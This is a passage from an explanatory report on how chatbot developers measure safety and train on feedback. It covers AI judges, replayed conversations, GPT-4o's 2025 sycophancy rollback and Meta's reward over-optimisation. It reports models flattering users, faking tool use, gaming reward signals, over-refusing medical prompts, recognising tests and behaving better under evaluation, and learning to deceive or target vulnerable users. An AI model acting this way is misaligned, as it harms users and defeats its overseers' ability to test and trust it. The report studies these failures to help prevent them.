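The correction is far less useful for rare events. In the earlier example, the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary messages. If it actually flagged 0.09% and the developer still assumed 0.1%, the corrected estimate of psychosis and mania would be slightly below zero. People would have to check nearly 400,000 ordinary messages to measure the false-alarm rate that precisely.

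It also fails if the judge grades one model more accurately than another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models' answers to exam questions and measured a judge's quality as q₀ + q₁ − 1, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. When Fiedler applied a single correction to both models, the comparison in one subject ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence.

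Fiedler tested factual accuracy, but safety training could easily produce the same effect, because it changes how a model's bad answers look. Suppose 10% of the old model's answers are unsafe, and the judge catches nine in ten of them because they are blunt. The new model gives unsafe answers 14% of the time, but it wraps them in warnings and polite phrases, so the judge catches only half. The measured rate of unsafe answers then falls from 9% to 7%, even though the true rate has risen. A developer can avoid this mistake by having people label a sample of answers from each new version instead of relying on the judge's past accuracy.

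Adding a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two judges that each miss 20% of unsafe answers will both miss only 4% if their errors are independent, but close to 20% if they learned from similar data and policies. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), an OpenAI model graded answers from 15 models made by four developers. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, acknowledged that this judge might favour models trained under the company's own policies. When they repeated the grading with another judge, only 5 of 105 pairs of models changed order. But the second judge was also an OpenAI model, so it may have had the same bias.

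A comparison with Anthropic's testing tool Petri is more reassuring. Across the 11 models covered by both rankings, 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order. Petri uses invented scenarios about serious dangers, whereas Sheahan and Carroll used ordinary chats. They suspect that both rankings may partly reflect how good the models are in general. If so, the agreement is weaker evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour.

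### Judges that also supply the training data

A judge's errors do more damage when its verdicts also train the model. In *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* (2025), Nghiem, Panda and colleagues trained four small open models for five cycles on harmful and harmless medical prompts. In each cycle, a judge classified the model's answers as acceptance, caution or refusal. The researchers turned these verdicts into training data, trained two candidates and kept the one the judge scored higher.

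In some runs the model judged itself. In others, the judge was a small Llama model, either in its original form or after training to imitate the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini grade every candidate but didn't use these grades to choose between them. The table shows the candidates they kept in the fifth cycle. Over-refusals in the table include cautious answers to harmless prompts as well as outright refusals.

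| Model | Judge during training | Over-refusal according to that judge | Over-refusal according to GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | Itself | 14% | 22% |
| Llama-8B | Itself | 74% | 28% |
| Meditron-8B (a medical model) | Itself | 41% | 53% |
| Mistral-7B | Itself | 0% | 18% |
| Meditron-8B | Original Llama-3B | 36% | 21% |
| Meditron-8B | Retrained Llama-3B | 9% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | Original Llama-3B | 34% | 23% |
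| Mistral-7B | Retrained Llama-3B | 12% | 33% |

A developer relying on Mistral's ratings of its own answers would never have noticed its over-refusal. Llama-8B instead overestimated over-refusal. In its second cycle, it put one candidate's over-refusal at 72%, while GPT-4o-mini put it at 20%. The researchers dropped that candidate because of Llama-8B's estimate, although GPT-4o-mini rated it as highly as the one they kept.

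Separate judges were not reliably better. The retrained Llama judge had matched GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on 86% of test answers, but it missed most of Meditron's over-refusals. One likely reason is that the model's answers changed with each cycle until they no longer resembled those the judge was trained on. Training a model to get a judge's approval may also favour the kinds of answer that the judge misclassifies.

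A model's initial agreement with GPT-4o-mini helped indicate whether its verdicts on itself would stay accurate. Agreement was highest for Llama-3B (a kappa of 0.59), whose verdicts on itself stayed fairly accurate, and lowest for Llama-8B (0.29). A developer could measure this agreement before the first cycle and after every later one.

GPT-4o-mini is only a stand-in for human judgement. The researchers compared its labels with their own for 200 answers and found good agreement (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81, where 1 is perfect). They didn't have clinicians grade the trained models, and they call human oversight indispensable. OpenAI's experience supports this view, since its automated test results and its clinicians' assessments differed widely on how much the October 2025 update had improved responses in sensitive conversations.

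### Tests built from real conversations

Developers can also make test prompts more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replays past ChatGPT conversations with a new model. Software picks a random user message, keeps the conversation up to that point and has the new model write the next response. A grader then checks the response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about using a tool. OpenAI uses the share of bad responses to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release, and can later check the forecast with the same grader.

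The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI compared these forecasts with its "challenging prompts", a collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and that the company uses for launch decisions. The comparison covered kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Where both methods applied, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time and the challenging prompts 54%, which is close to chance. The challenging prompts can still show whether a model handles hard cases well, but they don't reliably predict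 whether users will see more or less misbehaviour.

For GPT-5.4, the method was not more accurate overall than simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better mainly where rates had changed, which is where a forecast is most useful, but a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched. OpenAI first saw this fault in GPT-5.1 and now tracks it in later models. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the test system and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about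 2.5.

Replayed conversations also have limits that better engineering won't remove. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The new model writes only one response, in a conversation that an older model has already shaped, so the test can't show whether an hour with the new model would have left a distressed user better or worse off.

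These results also suggest caution about comparing traffic before and after an update. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, rates varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next. OpenAI changes its system instructions between releases, and people use ChatGPT differently at different times of year, so a fall in misbehaviour in the weeks after a release may have little to do with the retraining.

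Outsiders can use the same method with WildChat, the public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts identified the better of two models 64% of the time. For faults connected with tools and long tasks, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger than for other faults. In about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used, the user wrote only one or two messages.

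Developers also build tests from reported failures. For its October 2025 update, OpenAI built a set of long conversations from real-world scenarios that were likely to cause failures. Sets like this are good for checking whether an old fault has returned, but they can make any new version seem better than it is. Suppose a model fails on a certain prompt 30% of the time, and the prompt enters the set after one of those failures. The same model will pass 70% of the time when run again, without any retraining. The developer should therefore run the old model again alongside the new one and compare the fresh results.

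Someone also has to notice a failure before it can become a test. OpenAI uses AI judges to search past conversations for signs that a user's mood worsened and to assess whether the model caused it. The company uses mood only to find these cases and doesn't train models to improve users' moods. The search could find failures that users noticed but didn't report, though it couldn't find the ones they missed.

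### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better in a test than in use if it can tell the difference. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 full records of its own conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed conversations. Its reasoning relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py".

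A model may be able to spot a test when asked but not act on it, so the researchers also searched the model's private reasoning for signs that it was thinking about how people oversee or grade it. They found such thoughts in 62% to 76% of responses to tests for scheming and for cheating on tasks, compared with 0.12% of responses in real use. These thoughts also seemed to affect the model's decisions more often in such tests than in replayed conversations.

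The tests in this experiment covered scheming, cheating, coding and mathematics, so the figures don't show how often a model recognises a question about medicines as a test. Many of OpenAI's usual safety tests come from real conversations and probably give fewer clues that they are tests. The risk that a model recognises a test is greatest for invented scenarios, which are often the only way to test for something that has never happened.

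Repeated rounds could make the problem worse if the training exercises resemble the tests. OpenAI has published examples of a model's reasoning about which answer would earn the most reward, and that reasoning mentions both "the evaluation" and "the training environment". A model that has learned to look for signs that it is being graded may behave well whenever it finds them. Its test results would then improve while its behaviour in use stayed the same.

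### Who decides when the measures conflict

Developers use a release gate to turn all these results into a decision. The strictest kind rejects a model that fails any one test. Meta's and ReSI's gates both work this way, so at Meta higher engagement can't make up for a failed red-team review.

The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of tests, as it does with vetoes by individual clinicians. If a developer tracks 20 kinds of misbehaviour and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one test will raise an alarm 64% of the time when nothing is wrong, assuming the tests are independent. Staff who see an alarm before most releases will get used to overruling it. It is better to reserve vetoes for severe harms and to repeat any failed test on new prompts before acting on the result.

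Developers can instead combine the measures into one score, which moves the decision into the choice of weights. Nghiem and colleagues chose between candidates with

overall score = α × safety score + (1 − α) × (1 − over-refusal rate)

In one cycle, one version of Meditron had a safety score of 0.69 and an over-refusal rate of 26%, while another had 0.79 and 53%. Which version ranks higher depends on α, the weight given to safety in the combined score. At α = 0.6, the value the researchers used, the more permissive version scores 0.71 and the stricter one 0.66. At α = 0.8, the stricter version scores higher, at 0.73 to 0.70. The researchers suggest choosing the weight according to the use and the rules that apply to it. An assistant that helps patients decide where to seek care loses their trust if it keeps refusing, whereas one that advises clinicians on treatment should almost never comply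 with an unsafe request.

Some evidence about a model's safety is hard to express as a score. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, even though some of its testers had felt that something was off. A tester's unease is hard to weigh against a favourable A/B test, and the people who weigh it usually work for a company that wants to launch. A developer can reduce the temptation to explain away bad results by setting its limits for release, and naming who can waive them, before it sees any results.

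Williams and colleagues similarly fixed their hypotheses and predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, though they had updated their method after the model's release. They reported finding no support for one of their three hypotheses. They suggest that developers publish such forecasts in their safety reports, along with the rates they later observe. If a developer also published the limits in its release gate, outsiders could check whether a model that passed stayed within them once people were using it.

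## What happens when user approval becomes a training target

OpenAI released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o partly because users in an A/B test liked it. The company had also trained the update to earn users' approval, so the test and the training rewarded the same quality. OpenAI withdrew the update within days for sycophancy, or pleasing users at the expense of truth or their own interests.

### How flattery can win

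Here is an invented example. A man asks a chatbot about his plan to put his savings into a café, and his budget leaves out the rent. A candid answer points this out. A flattering answer praises his vision and mentions costs only in passing. The developer's main reward, which covers accuracy and helpfulness, gives the candid answer 1.0 and the flattering one 0.6. A second reward predicts whether the user will press thumbs-up, and gives them 0.2 and 0.9. The developer adds the second reward to the first with a weight *w*:

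candid answer = 1.0 + 0.2w

flattering answer = 0.6 + 0.9w

The flattering answer scores higher once 0.7w exceeds 0.4, which happens when *w* is above about 0.57.

Near that point, a small change in the weight can have a large effect. With the drift penalty described in the first section, training to the mathematical limit would multiply the odds of one answer over another by e^(gap / λ), where the gap is the difference in total reward. If λ = 0.01, a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer would end up giving about 148 candid answers for every flattering one at a weight of 0.5, but about seven flattering answers for every candid one at a weight of 0.6. Real training stops short of this limit but moves in the same direction.

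A developer can also cross the threshold without changing *w*. If other changes halve the influence of the main reward, flattery wins at any weight above 0.29. Two changes that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. Setting *w* to 0.4 on its own leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.12. On its own, a second change that favours the flattering answer by 0.15 would leave the candid answer ahead by 0.25. Together, they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.03, and a developer who had tested them separately would have approved both.

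### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI often tests small changes to its training separately, then combines them into one updated model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

In a review published on 2 May, OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believed that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. This explanation is plausible and matches the arithmetic above, but OpenAI published neither the weights nor an experiment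 that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

OpenAI's fixed tests and A/B test generally looked good, but neither was strong evidence against sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for it, although some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The A/B test used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns, and a model trained to earn thumbs-up would tend to do well on these whether or not its answers were better. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly" off. OpenAI relied on the users' reactions instead, and later described this as the wrong decision.

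The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Besides complimenting users, the withdrawn model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

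*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, attributes the fault to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose between several default personalities. In the May review, OpenAI said that personality problems could now block a release, even if nobody could measure them precisely and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, offer interested users an optional early trial, and announce even subtle updates publicly, including their known limitations.

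### Who knew what before the release

The New York Times gave a more critical account. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI had made daily and weekly return rates its main measures of success. A version called "HH" internally won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management approved it to favour engagement.

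OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, which seems to contradict the Times. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI meant that nobody had told testers to look for it. But if the Times is right, OpenAI's managers had the relevant warning and chose to discount it. A new sycophancy test would not have helped them unless a bad result could stop the release, so the promise to block releases is OpenAI's most important commitment.

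The trouble began before this update. In the Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Altman and other leaders received a wave of strange emails in March 2025 from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. According to The Decoder, the version OpenAI restored in April also had sycophancy problems. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These reports can't establish that the chatbot caused the crises, and the April update can't account for all of them because it was live for only a few days.

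### Simulated users who reward harm

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how much training on user approval could change a model's behavior. The researchers started with a small Llama 3 model that already had safety training. In each of four settings, other language models played the users and rated its answers. Each round, the researchers retrained the model on the conversations with especially good and especially bad ratings, using a relative of DPO that needs only single responses marked good or bad.

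| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish, sometimes with advice on carrying it out |
| Booking a trip | Good news, since the user can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, talk the user out of the trip or act as if nothing had happened |
| Advice about a first harmful act, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after going ahead | To leave out the drawbacks so that the user goes ahead |
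| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had behaved well in almost every case. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

In these runs, every user rewarded bad answers. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by giving most users good judgement. Only a minority, whose background suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, still rewarded encouragement. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the model learned to pick them out and encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice.

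Training on user approval can teach a model to harm even a small minority of users, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose ordinary users approve of 80% of sensible answers and 10% of harmful ones, while vulnerable users, who are 2% of the total, approve of 10% of sensible answers and 90% of harmful ones. A model that gives everyone sensible answers earns 78.6% approval, and one that gives everyone harmful answers earns 11.6%. A model that gives harmful answers only to the vulnerable users earns 80.2%. Once a model can tell the groups apart, training favours this selective behaviour however small the vulnerable group is. The developer would see approval rise by 1.6 points and would probably welcome the change.

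Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of mitigation, one of which was to mix ordinary safety data into the training. This did little, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. The model scored better on standard safety benchmarks but behaved just as harmfully in the therapy setting, so a developer might have taken the scores as proof that the mitigation had worked.

Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training was more effective. The researchers tried several versions of this filter, including a five-point harm scale and written principles, but none was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of trips instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users would probably discover a false booking when they tried to travel,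 but they might never realise that the chatbot had discouraged them to hide an error. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most blatant cases, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline conversations that remained.

Scores on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often changed little after training. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original, probably because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

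These experiments show that a model can learn to target vulnerable users, but not how often real products do so. Language models played all the users, and the researchers told them what to reward. The harmful-advice setting is especially artificial because its users enjoyed the harmful act and then rated the chatbot more highly. GPT-4o-mini provided the filter and most of the harm ratings, so both would miss any manipulation it failed to recognise. Testing with real users would have been costly and ethically difficult. The researchers argued that their conclusion holds as long as a few real people reward answers that harm them.

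### What later work adds

Later research on real conversations supports that assumption. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) covers 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. A Claude model rated each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over their decisions. Conversations with this potential received thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Severe potential to distort beliefs, such as confirming a delusion about a government plot, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The chatbot most often caused moderate or severe distortion of beliefs by validating what the user already thought. This is good evidence that a thumbs-up can reward harmful agreement. The study doesn't test whether training on thumbs-up would teach a model to seek out the people who give it.

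Approval also depends on who gives it and how the developer asks. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used software to measure how much responses validated a user's claims, then checked which responses people had chosen in three public datasets. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which people chose the more validating response minus the share in which they chose the less validating one.

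| Dataset | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for validation was modest, and much of it was harmless because people also like validation when they are right. But users of Chatbot Arena, whose votes most resemble a thumbs-up, clearly favoured validation when their moral claims were wrong. Their overall gap also grew from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high. The three datasets contain different questions, so the contrast between them can't all be due to who was choosing. Still, it suggests that developers can reduce the pressure towards flattery by changing whom they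 ask and what they ask them to judge.

Other researchers doubt that preferences are the main cause of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, studied three families of small open models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. They tested whether the models abandoned correct answers when a user objected, echoed users' opinions, and protected users' self-image. After supervised fine-tuning but before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

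Earlier evidence was mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) mentions a study that found sycophancy in models trained only to predict text, and a later check that did not find it in OpenAI's models at that stage. Yang and colleagues' findings don't rule out OpenAI's thumbs reward as a cause of sycophancy, since their models learned from preference pairs, not live users' reactions. But the findings suggest that a developer who stopped using thumbs-up would still have a sycophantic model, because it would also have learned flattery from the text and example answers it imitated.

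### Meta's version 12

Over-optimisation means pushing a model so far towards a measured reward that the thing the reward stood for gets worse. The twelfth version of Meta's chat characters provides real measurements of this. As the last section described, reward models preferred this version on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, though on only 43.7% of internal prompts. Nie and colleagues nevertheless saw engagement depth fall by 2.9%.

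A reward model is most reliable for responses similar to those it learned from. Reinforcement learning favors the responses that score highest, and if it goes too far, it produces responses unlike any that annotators have judged, whose scores are partly guesswork. The overuse of emojis had already begun in version 11, but that version's engagement depth rose by 18.2%, so the A/B test did not reveal the problem.

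The 70.7% should itself have raised suspicion, since Meta's successful versions after launch had figures between 50% and 65%. Meta's rule is now to stay below 65% and ideally near 60%. In effect, the rule limits how much a model can change in one round, so Meta can collect labels on the new model's responses and update the reward model before changing the model further.

Engagement recovered in versions 13 to 15, which kept to the limit. Meta had also changed its annotation guidelines and training data to reduce emojis, so the limit may not fully explain the recovery. The exact threshold is based on eight versions released after launch, only one of which failed. It also protects engagement rather than users' welfare, so a version that flattered people effectively could score 60% and pass.

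Version 12 was only partly trained on user approval. Its reward model learned from paid annotators' choices, and Meta used predictions of thumbs-up just to help select training examples. Over-optimisation can therefore happen with any imperfect reward. Users' approval carries an additional risk. A chatbot has information about the user it is talking to and can learn to exploit it, but it usually has none about the annotator who will later judge its answer.

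### Why developers still need users' reactions

Users' conversations expose faults that developers and annotators miss. Meta's characters often answered Hindi messages in English, and the reward model made this worse by favouring the English responses. Nie and colleagues collected failures from live traffic, built training data from them and gathered new comparisons to correct the reward model. On a set of difficult cases, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%. Feedback also helped OpenAI realise over a weekend that its April update was a mistake. Users' thumbs-up ratings had helped cause the problem, but the same users could recognise it once they had seen enough of the model.

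A second argument is that ignoring what users want is paternalistic. Users made this complaint in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days of that month. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or friend, and 13% described depending on it, for example for work. Many writers objected to losing the choice as much as to losing the model. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found similar themes in about 57,000 posts, of which 15% were about experiences with GPT-4o and another 15% were about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust it.

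OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, but announced in January 2026 that it would retire the model on 13 February. According to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which could mean about 100,000 people. Users protested again, and some tried to build copies of it. Many disliked the newer models' colder manner and the safeguards that discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o.

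These protests are weak evidence about what most users want, since the posts that Lai studied came from 381 accounts, all writing in English on one platform. The protests are also ambiguous evidence about users' welfare. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make their attachment a safety concern. But people can be attached to a model and still benefit from it, and those who had built their work around GPT-4o lost something real whether or not it flattered them. OpenAI could have addressed part of their complaint by giving longer notice, without training future models on their approval.

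OpenAI compromised by letting users of newer models choose a friendly style and adjust the warmth. This respects their choice, but warmth may reduce accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), models retrained to sound warmer gave wrong answers 7.6 percentage points more often on ordinary questions and 11.0 points more often when the user also stated a belief. A warmth setting that changes only the model's instructions may reduce accuracy less than retraining does.

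Personal information can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. This lends some support to OpenAI's suspicion about memory, so developers should test models with these features switched on.

### Testing the remedies

OpenAI's first proposed remedy was to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. *RLHS* (2025) reports a test in which simulated customers asked a chatbot which product to buy. When they rated the advice immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit to them fell below zero. The chatbot learned, for instance, to falsely claim that a product had 8K resolution. When customers rated the advice after seeing a simulated outcome, the chatbot admitted what the product lacked, and customers did better.

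Waiting to ask users for ratings helps if they eventually find out what went wrong, as a traveller with a false booking would, but some never do. In the Claude.ai conversations, most users who had acted on a false belief validated by the chatbot still held that belief and expressed no regret. Many might have rated the chatbot highly even if a developer had asked them months later.

Long-term satisfaction is also hard to measure, and developers may be tempted to track how often users return instead. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe research by OpenAI and MIT that included a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long study of 981 people. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, since lonely or distressed people may use ChatGPT more. But a company that treats frequent use as a sign of satisfaction would still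 count some of these users as highly satisfied when they are doing badly.

A developer can also cap the weight on approval. In a live test of Meta's assistant, Han and colleagues kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and gave predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
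|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Capping the reward's weight reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it. The researchers saw obvious exploitation of the reward, such as saying goodbye at every turn, only at the higher weight, and they considered the lower weight, 0.1, a healthy balance. But the lower weight already produced about 60% of the increase in "bye" seen at the higher weight, and the safety score fell by a similar amount at both. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, although a question is sometimes the safest reply. The gain in hearts at the lower weight could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 19%.

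No single cap on the weight given to user approval can protect every candid answer, either. In the café example, the candid answer led by 0.4 on the main reward, so the flattering answer could win only if that weight exceeded 0.57. If the flaw in the plan were subtler and the lead only 0.1, a weight of 0.15 would be enough.

Han and colleagues suggest a stricter rule for future work that counts predicted hearts only when a response already scores well for helpfulness. If the minimum helpfulness score were 0.8, the flattering answer about the café would get no credit for pleasing the user. This looks better than a cap, but it works only if the main reward detects flattery, and a polished flattering answer might still reach the minimum.

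The remaining remedy is a separate sycophancy test, which would have given OpenAI's managers a number to compare with the A/B results in April 2025. Such a test has to distinguish flattery from justified agreement. If the woman from the first section correctly tells the chatbot that her cold remedy contains paracetamol, the chatbot should change its advice. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that reducing users' influence on a model can also make it worse at accepting valid corrections. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore check whether the user's claim is valid before they count agreement as a fault. Their automated grader matched the human verdict on about 92% of examples.

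Even a well-designed test can miss a model that flatters only certain people, as the benchmarks did in the 2024 experiments. Test questions written for many kinds of user, including dependent and distressed ones, would make this selective flattery easier to detect. Developers should also examine how the model responds to the conversations used in its training, because those contain the cues it may have learned to exploit. Outside testers rarely have access to these conversations, so the developer would have to run this check itself or give them access.

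## Unrepresentative and manipulated feedback

Honest feedback can mislead a developer. People who give a flattering answer a thumbs-up usually mean it. Feedback from too narrow a group is also misleading, because a model trained on it will suit those people and may serve others badly. Other feedback is manipulated by people who vote or label in order to steer the model. Developers correct a narrow sample by listening to more people and resist manipulation by ignoring some of them, so fixing one problem can make the other worse.

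### How far safety ratings differ between groups

Safety labels usually come from three to five people per conversation, which is too few to compare groups. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had 123 Americans of different ages and ethnic groups rate the same 350 conversations, in which testers had tried to provoke a chatbot. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 ratings per conversation. If a rater answered yes to any of 16 questions on topics such as harm, bias and misinformation, the rating counted as "unsafe". About 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". A companion set of 990 conversations has 60 to 70 ratings each, from 173 people in India and the United States.

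The crowd was much more permissive than the in-house experts who write the guidelines for raters. A majority of raters disagreed with the expert label on 34% of the 350 conversations. The expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe on 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened on only 4%. Some of the conversations that only the expert called unsafe may breach policy in ways that few members of the public would mind, such as a chatbot promoting a brand. But a developer can't assume that widening the pool of raters will make a model more cautious.

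*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) combines both sets, with more than 100,000 ratings. Ethnicity or gender alone predicted little, but some combinations predicted more. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to do so. Indigenous raters reacted most strongly to severity. Their estimated chance of saying "unsafe" rose from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for extreme ones, while the chance for White raters rose by only 11 percentage points. Only ten raters were Indigenous, so one or two unusual people could have produced much of that difference. The paper also contradicts itself on whether older or younger raters were stricter.

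In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) traced such differences into trained models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts on five-point scales. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did, and conservatives rated them about 27% higher than liberals did. These percentages most likely describe odds, so the gaps are smaller than they sound. If half of women called a response toxic, 18% lower odds would mean that about 45% of men did.

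Ali and colleagues then trained separate models on ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Training on ratings from liberal rather than conservative raters, or from White rather than Black raters, raised scores for emotional awareness by about 5 points. The choice of raters therefore has a measurable but modest effect on a model. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring and agreed with human experts 85% of the time, so its scores for emotional awareness may reflect some groups' views more closely than others'.

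People within a group also disagreed a great deal. On toxicity, agreement within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A developer therefore cannot learn what a group thinks by adding two or three of the group's members to its pool.

### Whose favourite model wins

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models about subjects of their choice, including controversial ones, and to rate the answers. The ratings measure what people liked, not whether the answers were safe. But few other datasets link so many ratings to detailed profiles of the raters, and *PRISM-X* (2026) still uses PRISM for research on personalised models.

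The models' rankings changed with the sample. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when the sample included only Americans, and Mistral 7B rose seven places when it included only Africans. Performance also varied by topic. The open model Zephyr did well on controversial topics but poorly when people could talk about anything.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a small group picks one model for everybody. They drew groups from a sample matched to the American census, let each group choose its favourite, and measured how much other people liked the choice. Smaller groups more often picked a model that the population liked less. Groups of men tended to pick models that suited everyone else less well. Groups of 100 White people did slightly better than mixed groups of 100 for the population as a whole but worse for people who were not White, so a developer that looked only at average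 satisfaction would have preferred the all-White panel.

No choice of model could have pleased everyone, since even the most popular one had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's favourite when it appeared beside three others. The dataset also has gaps. All participants spoke English and worked on an online platform for paid studies, and White, Western and educated people were overrepresented.

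### What pooling does

Even a perfectly representative sample leaves the problem of combining people's answers. Suppose 60 people mildly prefer answer A to answer B and gain 1 point each from it, while 40 are badly served by A and lose 5 points each:

average effect of A = (60 × 1 − 40 × 5) / 100 = −1.4

The labels record only that 60% chose A. As with the split among clinicians discussed earlier, the Bradley-Terry formula fits those labels best when the difference in scores equals the logarithm of the odds:

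r_A − r_B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

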